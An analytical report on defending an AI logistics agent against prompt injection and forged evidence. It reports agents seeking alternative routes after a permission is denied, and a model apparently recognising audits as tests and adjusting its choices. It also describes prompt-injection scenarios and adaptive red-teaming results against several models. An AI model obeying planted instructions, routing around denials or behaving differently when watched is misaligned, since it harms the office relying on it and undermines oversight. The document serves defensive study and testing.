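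Two-person control requires two authorised people for a grave action. In a US missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Delegated authority lets a subordinate decide alone up to a stated limit, such as the largest contract a purchasing officer may sign.

| Practice | Software form | Example for the supply-planning agent |
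|---|---|---|
| Need to know | Least privilege: an agent gets only the access its task requires | It sees shipment numbers and deadlines, but not what the crates contain |
| Compartmentation | Separate agents for separate data | One agent reads outside email and another handles the unit's requests |
| Two-person control | Approval by a person or a second system | An officer confirms a diversion |
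| Delegated authority | Caps on spending, on the number of actions and on who can receive messages | It may delay three routine shipments a day |

Whether someone can undo an action also matters. A commander can recall a bomber but not a missile, and would delegate the two decisions differently.

Need to know and compartmentation mainly protect secrets. An agent that doesn't know which crate holds the spare parts can't reveal the location, but it can still believe a false closure notice. Caps on an agent's actions apply whatever caused the action, so they limit the harm from false evidence as well as from prompt injection.

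Least privilege must limit which actions the agent can take, as well as which systems it can log in to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. A login that lets the agent update arrival times may also let it cancel bookings. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) recommends strictly separating tools that only read from tools that act.

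The office also has to restrict the effect in every tool that can produce it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents look for another path after someone denies a request. If the office stops the agent from placing holds in the shipping system but lets it email the freight company, the agent may ask the company to hold the ship.

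### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns compartmentation into a test for a single agent. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with outsiders.

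The rule builds on what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can combine the three to steal data. In Meta's example, untrusted content in a spam email tells an assistant to collect private messages from the user's inbox and forward them.

Removing any one property breaks the chain. The assistant could read email only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also exchange one property for another during a session, such as by browsing the web first, then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

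The supply-planning agent has all three: it reads strangers' emails, has access to data on a military unit's shortages, and can reroute ships. The office could split it into two agents, much as CaMeL separates its two models. A reading agent would fill in a form with the berth number, "open" or "closed", and the dates. An acting agent would receive only the form, which has no field that could hold a hidden order.

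However, a false closure still fits the form. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to protect against what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's response. For a logistics office, misinformation can be the most damaging outcome, because even an agent with no power to act can persuade an officer to hold the ship.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

The main official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced its release on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

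One of their scenarios resembles the logistics office. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

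The agencies' remedies cover all the practices in the table above:

- Agents get the minimum access for each task, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions. Software checks their authority at every request, not just at start-up.
- Separate agents do separate jobs, with roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". No agent can change its own privileges or write to the logs.
- Several agents must approve an action with moderate stakes. High-stakes actions need a person's approval as well.
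- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need a person. The agent doesn't.
- Organisations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and keep a way to return to an earlier state.

The agencies present these as best practices, without figures for how much each one helps. They want an uncertain agent to stop and refer the matter to a person. Stopping is safe for an agent that deletes files, but in the port example it would delay the shipment, so the office needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Approval by several agents also depends on them not all making the same mistake.

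Taken literally, the advice on low-risk tasks would rule out letting an agent control urgent military spare parts. The office could still let the agent read, compare sources and draft plans.

### When two checkers fail together

Suppose that each of two checkers misses one bad action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in a hundred. More generally, if each misses a share *p* and their mistakes have correlation φ, the share that both miss is

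*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and φ = 0.39, this is 4.5%. The second checker then catches just over half of what the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths.

The value 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters would be worth as much as the panel. For *k* models the formula is

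*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. At this correlation, no number of extra models could raise the figure above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Using models from different companies barely helped. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39 across companies and about 0.44 within one. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some "mistakes" may only have been disagreements with the majority. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. Kohli estimates that human panels contain roughly twice as many independent votes as the models do,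 which is still far from full independence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice benchmark, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer over 99% of the time when both were wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection. A customer who bought both as a safeguard would have had almost no protection.

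A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. Even forecasters who worked separately would show some correlation, because a surprising event makes almost all of them wrong in the same direction.

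Some evidence also supports voting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. The paper still treats a difference in vendor as weak evidence that models fail independently, and recommends remeasuring the correlation between their failures whenever a model changes.

Most of these mistakes happened without an adversary. An adversary chooses inputs that cause mistakes, which makes a second copy of the same model a particularly poor check. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran 2,679 prompt injections that had each succeeded against at least one model. Only 2.5% of them worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But when injections were rerun on the same Claude or GPT model they had already succeeded against, at least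 half worked again.

A weaker model is probably a poor check on a stronger one. The 44 injections that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none of the injections that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The sample is small, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. Still, an office that uses a second model as a check should choose one at least as hard to fool as the first.

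*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that copies of a model make independent errors if they run with different random seeds, the numbers that vary a model's output from one run to the next. This may hold for occasional slips, but every copy still reads the same forged notice, so the notice can fool them all.

Shared mistakes also affect which cases a person should check. An office might save time by sending an officer only the cases on which its agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) modelled nine voters and a verifier who errs 2% of the time. A shared failure affected the voters in 10% of cases. When it made each voter wrong 80% of the time in those cases, checking close votes left 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for checking the same number at random. At 90%, random checks did better, leaving 9.4%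 wrong compared with 10.0% for checking close votes. The voters then mostly agreed on the wrong answer, so few of the wrong verdicts came from close votes.

Human two-person control has a similar weakness. It stops one launch officer from acting alone, but both officers may turn their keys if they receive a forged order with valid codes. Checking another source protects against false evidence better than having a second person read the same source.

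### What human approvers notice

A person doesn't share all of a model's weaknesses, but approving requests all day is dull. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

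The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for automated approval, so officers handling real shipments may do better. But ordinary users of the product also approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people examine plans more carefully than single steps.

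*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem by comparing a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second nominally provides more oversight, but its reviewer is likely to approve a malicious request. An office should therefore ration its approvers' attention, or users may stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports, and 80 of those 105 involved automatic approval.

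The information in an approval request also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, but it built that file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

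| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two rows could differ by chance. For the port, "Hold shipment 4417?" is a poor request. A better one would read "Hold urgent parts until Tuesday. The only evidence is the port's page, and another ship was unloading at the berth at 09:40."

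People do worse when nobody asks them for a decision. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a general notice at the start noticed anything odd. The figure rose to 25% when an alert interrupted people at the suspicious output. Technical professionals did slightly worse than others, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so small differences between groups mean little. Some people who missed the attack said the warnings had made them trust the agent more.

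Setting limits in advance doesn't help much if the agent only has to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 of the overreaching actions went through, 133 with the person's approval. The group blocked less overreach than people who judged every action separately. A rule of "never" is safer than "ask" for the most serious actions.

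*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the right expertise and adding deliberate friction. A telephone call to the port is useful friction because it also brings in new evidence.

### Limits for the supply-planning agent

The office can set each limit by asking how much harm an action would do if the evidence for it were false, and how easily someone could undo it. The delays below are rough guesses for the invented office.

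| Action | What it requires | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Read sources, draft plans, warn the staff | Nothing | None |
| Delay a routine shipment by up to a day | Nothing, up to three shipments a day | None |
| Hold an urgent shipment for up to two hours, once | A second report with a separate origin, such as ship positions | Seconds to minutes |
| Hold it for longer | An officer who has telephoned the terminal | 15 minutes by day, perhaps hours at night |
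| Divert a ship | The same call, and a second officer's approval | 30 minutes by day, perhaps hours at night |
| Write to an outsider | Fixed wording, or an officer's approval | None for fixed wording |
| Change its own permissions, its standing instructions or the record of sources | The agent can't do this | Does not apply |

If nobody extends the two-hour hold, it expires and the ship sails, so an adversary gains little from striking while the duty officer is asleep. If the closure turns out to be real, the ship can wait offshore or go to another port. The agent can use the short hold only once per shipment, because otherwise an adversary could trigger a dozen in a row.

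The longer hold depends on the telephone call, because an officer who only reads the agent's summary may be deceived by the same notice. The officer should also be able to change the action, for instance by extending the hold for three hours instead of until Tuesday. Amazon's agent platform has an approval tier of this kind, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

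The cap on routine delays allows a rough estimate of the worst case:

greatest loss = actions allowed per day × harm per action × days until someone notices

If the agent is capped at delaying three shipments a day by one day each, and the staff take four days to notice, the office loses at most 12 shipment-days. A lower cap or a daily review would reduce that. There also has to be a cap for the whole organisation, because if 200 offices use the same model, one forged text could deceive all their agents on the same morning and delay 600 shipments.

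### What the limits cost

Organisations deploy agents to save work, and every limit on an agent reduces that saving. CaMeL lowered the two strongest models' success on professional tasks by 13.4 percentage points. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the most informative request took people twice as long to judge as the ordinary one and led them to reject slightly more legitimate work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automated approval produce about 25% more proposed code changes, although keen users may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

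Tiresome limits can also make an agent less safe, because users may turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start in a mode that skips all permission requests.

Limits need to cover only a few actions. Suppose a supply-planning agent takes 200 actions a day and five of them each need a 15-minute call, which adds up to 75 minutes. Having an officer approve all 200 at 33 seconds each would take 110 minutes, and by the end he would probably be approving actions without reading them.

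Limits enforced by software can interfere even less with legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rules. It cut the unsafe actions that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with only a small loss of legitimate work. This works when the rules can define what is unsafe, such as sending raw invoices, but no rule can establish whether a berth is really closed.

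The reply is less convincing when most of an agent's actions are both serious and urgent. The Department of War's Agent Network is meant to give commanders options within seconds, and a 15-minute call about each one would make that impossible. A force in that position has to accept a larger possible loss or use a slower process, and the five countries' cyber agencies advise the slower process.

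## Testing the defence against an adversary who adapts

An office can confirm in an afternoon that its software applies a cap on diversions, but it needs a different kind of test to find out whether the right ships sail on the right days while somebody is lying to the agent. Armed forces have long distinguished between these two kinds of test. Testing AI agents is harder still because an adversary can keep revising the lie. A test that uses only fixed lies can make a defence look almost perfect when it would fail most of the time against an adversary who adapts.

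### How forces test themselves

In an exercise, a red team might attack a unit's position, break into its network or feed it false reports, and assessors then examine what the unit did. Davitch wants red teams to plant falsehoods in readiness exercises, and proposes judging the result using the kill chain, the series of steps from noticing a target to attacking it. While the red team supplies false information, imitated radio messages or deepfake orders, the unit has to move a target from "detect" to "engage" without a break, a long delay or a serious mistake. Separate scores for perception, judgment and decision show where a failure began.

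Military planners distinguish measures of performance, which show whether people carried out a procedure properly, from measures of effectiveness, which show whether the procedure achieved its purpose. Davitch's measures of performance include a clean quarterly audit of procedures and committing more than 90% of the programme's money by the end of the financial year. The kill-chain test is a measure of effectiveness.

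Davitch expects measures of performance to be more useful at first, because they confirm that the programme is on track. That makes sense for a 36-month programme, but an office whose agent already reads strangers' emails needs measures of effectiveness now.

The U.S. Army judges its own deceptions by their direct contribution to the mission. By the same standard, a defence fails if it detects a forged closure notice but the ship still stays in port.

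Davitch's test needs a comparison run without deception. If a unit takes six hours to engage a target while the red team is lying to it, the assessors need to know how long the unit takes without the lies to work out how much delay they caused. Repeating the exercise is expensive, and people who have encountered false information once will look for it the next time. An agent with no record of earlier tasks can take the same test a thousand times without learning to expect deception.

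### A test plan for the supply-planning agent

The office can run several versions of one task, changing only what the agent reads and whether the berth is really open. The agent works in a simulated shipping system, which records its actions without moving any real ships.

| Version | The berth is really | What the agent reads | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Open | The port's page with no notice | The ship sails |
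| Genuine closure | Closed | A true closure notice | The ship waits |
| False closure | Open | A forged notice in the port's usual format | The ship sails on time |
| False opening | Closed | The port's page with the notice removed | The ship waits |
| Forged order | Open | A supplier's email with an instruction to divert | The ship sails to the planned port |
| Harmless addition | Open | An unrelated notice as long as the forged one | The ship sails |

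The harmless addition shows whether a longer page alone disturbs the agent, a comparison that AgentLSD lacked. The genuine closure should look as urgent as the forged one. In both false versions, the simulation must also contain some evidence of the truth, such as ship positions or an officer who answers the telephone. Without that evidence, the agent can only guess, and the test only measures whether its guess is the one the office prefers.

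The office should run each version many times, because the agent's responses vary. It should report harmful and legitimate actions side by side, because an agent that never holds a ship would get a perfect score on false closures but fail on every genuine one.

The main score should be whether the ship did the right thing. The measures of performance, which come from the agent's logs, help explain a bad result. They include whether the agent opened a second source, recorded where the claim came from and contacted the duty officer. An agent that held its ship without checking the position feed needs a different fix from one that saw another ship unloading and held its ship anyway.

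The test must not put the agent on guard. Warning the agent that "some of these documents may be false" is itself a defence, and so is asking it to rate a notice before acting on it. The office should include either one in the test only if the agent will also have it in normal use.

A model may also work out that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had investigators look at the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. They found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

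Those audits did not measure resistance to forged port notices, but an agent that suspects it is being tested could well check more carefully than it does in ordinary work. The best remedy is to build the tests from the office's own past tasks, with real ship names and the usual irrelevant messages in the inbox. Human tests have the same weakness, since soldiers know when they are in an exercise, and it is harder to remove there.

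The office should also record the exact settings of every run. Gray Swan, the security company that tests Anthropic's models, found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering. The error affected figures that Anthropic had already published.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Researchers often test a defence on attacks that others have already published. Those attacks worked against some earlier model, but nobody designed them to beat the new defence, so a low success rate may mean only that old attacks have stopped working.

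Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran new attacks on 12 published defences. The defences, which included special prompts and extra training, were meant to stop either prompt injection or users getting forbidden answers. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. Three kinds were automated, and the fourth relied on people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. All four followed the same cycle of trying something, looking at the result and revising.

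Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

The attackers had large amounts of computing power and in some cases access to a model's internal workings. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could hold and left open how much it would cost to break. They used different tests for different defences, so we can't use their results to rank the 12 defences. An ordinary criminal might give up where these attackers succeeded, but having to rent computing for a few days would not stop an intelligence service that wanted to delay military supplies.

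Even a single exchange can help an attacker. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defending model's earlier replies and changes its approach, while the defending model treats every round as new. When the researchers counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0–1%. A test that stopped after one turn would miss anything the attacker learned from being refused. If the supply-planning agent keeps no record of earlier tasks, it also treats every attempt as new.

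### The latest results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has results from fixed and adaptive tests. Gray Swan built the fixed benchmark with several model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from public competitions because they worked on several models. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

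| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company in this comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

For the adaptive test, Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The safeguard in the table is software that inspects tool output and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. All the models could reason before answering.

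| Attacker | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts with safeguard | Scenarios broken with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Earlier | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Stronger | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
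| Stronger | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The stronger attacker broke Opus 5 in every coding scenario, even with the safeguard, although the model did very well on the fixed benchmark and its browser results led The Decoder to suggest that it might have solved prompt injection there. The safeguard stopped most of that attacker's otherwise successful attempts on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 but protected very few scenarios, because an attacker with 200 attempts can still break a scenario when most of them fail.

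These adaptive tests are harsh because the attacker trained on the same scenarios that Gray Swan then used for the test. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. An adversary who rehearses on a copy of the model avoids some of the risk of being caught.

The Fable 5.1 results also include responses from an older model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filters can pass it requests that might involve hacking. In the stronger coding test this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filters may have sent Opus 4.8 the more dangerous requests, so the comparison may understate its robustness. Still, an office that chooses Fable 5.1 for its robustness could have a weaker model reading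 some of its hostile content, so it should test the whole product as its staff will use it.

Changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret. In February, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. On graphical-interface tasks, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. By September, Fable 5.1 was broken on only two of 14 such tasks, with 200 attempts at each. The coding results got worse, at least partly because Gray Swan had built a better attacker. A customer comparing this year's score with last year's needs to know whether the attacker is the same.

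The newer Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Another newer model, Fable 5.2, came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Public competitions bring in more varied attackers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and had to keep the user from noticing. Every model failed at least once, but one successful attack was enough to count as a failure, and each model faced about 21,000 attacks on average. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) reports a 100% success rate for an earlier Gray Swan competition because attackers eventually broke every agent, though they achieved a violation in about one chat in 25 (4%).

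The government institutes also test systems directly. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to fix products and further train its filters. OpenAI set up special configurations to help the testers. Testers with such access probably find flaws that an outsider would miss, but a success rate can't be calculated from the number of reports.

The tests in Anthropic's card count an attack as successful if the model follows a planted instruction, so the office has to measure for itself how often attacks that use false evidence succeed.

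### The arithmetic of repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An adversary whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and better than even odds after 69. To keep the chance over 100 attempts below 5%, the office would need to reduce the adversary's success rate to about one in 2,000 attempts.

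The same arithmetic limits what a test with no failures can prove. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent trials. So 300 passes are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but an adversary with 100 attempts could still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, and the published results show how much this matters. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the other figures come from the earlier attacker in Anthropic's coding test.

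| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

The formula overestimates the risk here mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time on half its tasks and never on the other half, for an average failure rate of 1%. An adversary who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen task then has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, rather than the 63% the formula gives. But an adversary who finds out which tasks are weak will keep attacking them, so the office should review the results task by task and set tighter limits on the weak ones.

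Other kinds of dependence can raise or lower the risk. An adversary who learns from each failure does better on later attempts than the formula predicts. But if staff notice a failed attempt, there may be no further attempts. Agents that share a model tend to either all resist a given text or all fail. This makes the chance that at least one fails lower than the formula predicts, but the chance that dozens fail at once much higher.

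### Who gains more from cheap rehearsal

Deceiving a general staff takes effort and equipment that a commander could otherwise use against the enemy directly. In the U.S. Army, even a tactical deception needs approval from two levels up. By contrast, an adversary of the logistics office can rehearse on a copy of the model and then send many emails with almost no effort or expense.

If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. At ten cents an attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, each success costs $100. A defence that cut the success rate to a tenth of that would raise the cost to $1,000, which might deter a thief but not a state that wants to stop spare parts from reaching a military unit.

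Being noticed can cost the adversary far more. Suppose one attempt in 100 leads the office to uncover the method and warn others, and the method was worth $50,000 to the adversary. This adds $500 to the expected cost of each attempt, so a success now costs about $500,000. On these invented figures, noticing a small share of the attempts deters the adversary more than making the agent ten times harder to fool. But noticing attempts doesn't make rehearsal on a private copy more expensive.

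Defenders can also rehearse attacks with little effort by automating them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) says the company built an automated attacker because existing red-teaming methods don't scale and its latest models had already reached the top of the common robustness tests. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. It had a success rate of 84%, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*. Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had called human red-teamers the most effective source of tailored attacks. Training against GPT-Red cut GPT-5.6's failures on the hardest benchmark to a sixth of their earlier level.

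OpenAI doesn't plan to release GPT-Red, so for now the company has a better automated attacker than most adversaries do, but a capable state could build its own.

For prompt injection, large developers probably gain more from easy rehearsal than most attackers do. A program can check whether an agent sent a forbidden message, so developers can score millions of attempts automatically, and one improved model protects all its users. The advantage is far from complete, as the 38 broken scenarios show.

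False evidence favours the adversary more. To score a test, someone has to decide whether the berth is closed and what evidence an honest port would leave. A developer has little reason to do that for one port, but an adversary who wants to delay one shipment has good reason to study it. The office has to do this work itself, but software can then run the tests quickly. Twenty past tasks in six versions, with 20 runs of each, come to 2,400 runs, which could finish overnight, whereas a 48-hour exercise occupies a whole unit.

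After each round, a person who knows shipping should pick the false notices that came closest to working and revise them, perhaps with a model's help. The office should fix the number of rounds in advance and report it with the success rate. It should also hold back some tasks until the end, because a defence that has improved over ten rounds on the same 20 tasks may have improved little on others.

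## Responding when a deception is found

Suppose the duty officer calls the terminal and learns that the berth is open and the closure notice is forged. The officer can release the ship at once. But the agent may already have delayed two other shipments because of the notice, and written in its notes that this port closes berths without warning. The office also has to decide whether to let the adversary know that the trick failed.

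### The commander's options

The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate confirming a deception from responding to it. Once staff have confirmed one, a working group goes back through earlier intelligence to find out what else it affected. The result may be a small change to a planning assumption or a completely different approach to the operation. The group then gives the commander a choice of responses:

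- **Ignore it.** The force shows no sign of having noticed, but bases its plans on what the adversary is really doing. This protects the method of detection, which the adversary could otherwise learn to defeat.
- **Expose it.** Publicity can embarrass the adversary, weaken his position with allies, or persuade him that deception costs too much.
- **Exploit it.** The force pretends to believe the story, so that the adversary keeps spending resources on it, and then does something unexpected when he tries to take advantage.
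- **Defeat it.** The force destroys or degrades the adversary's means of deceiving.

The logistics office could respond in each of these ways. It could let the ship sail and say nothing, or announce that the port's page carried a forgery. It could reply to the adversary's email that the shipment will wait until Tuesday, and meanwhile send the parts by road. Or it could help the port authority shut the intruder out of its website.

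### Acting on a discovery or hiding it

Britain's Double-Cross System is the best-known case of exploitation. During the Second World War MI5, the British security service, caught German spies and persuaded many of them to work as double agents. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee decided what these agents could tell Germany. Imprisoning all the spies would have been safer in the short term, but Germany might have replaced them with others whom MI5 couldn't find. By using them as double agents, Britain learned what Germany wanted to know and could supply the answers.

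To keep the agents credible, the British had to give away true information. They planned for Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo, to send his German controllers a genuine warning of the Normandy landings, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Three days after the landings, he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that a larger attack would follow near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks, though fake radio traffic and dummy equipment also supported the story.

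The Double-Cross System depended on conditions that a logistics office lacks. MI5 controlled practically every German spy in Britain, so few honest reports contradicted the false ones, and decrypted messages showed what Germany believed. The office can't stop the adversary from checking the ship's public position. It also has less to gain by keeping quiet, because a forger can replace an exposed notice in minutes, while Germany needed months to establish a spy. Meanwhile, other companies are still reading the forgery.

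Staying silent for a few hours may still be worthwhile if the port authority needs the time to trace the intruder. Otherwise, the office should correct its own decisions and warn the port privately by calling a telephone number already on file. A more ambitious response needs a military or intelligence authority that can weigh it against other operations.

### Burn notices and Curveball

A burn notice is a formal message in which an intelligence service tells everyone who uses a source that he is a fabricator or otherwise unreliable. Its readers should stop using his reports and also take the much harder step of reconsidering any conclusion that rested on them.

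"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi who arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999 and described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that a key part of the American case against Iraq rested on his word alone, even though others had already cast serious doubt on it.

Several people tried to warn their superiors about Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, one CIA officer described calling the agency's director, George Tenet, around midnight before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations. Tenet did not recall the warning. Two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The presidential commission on the failure judged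 that analysts were "unduly wedded to a source" that supported their assumptions (reproduced in OnTheIssues, 2005). The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports only in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

A prompt notice can fail too. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice discrediting another Iraqi defector, whose account of mobile laboratories had seemed to confirm Curveball's. The notice did not remove his claims from the analyses that already contained them, and they still appeared in that October's national intelligence estimate and in Powell's speech.

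### How bad information survives in an agent's memory

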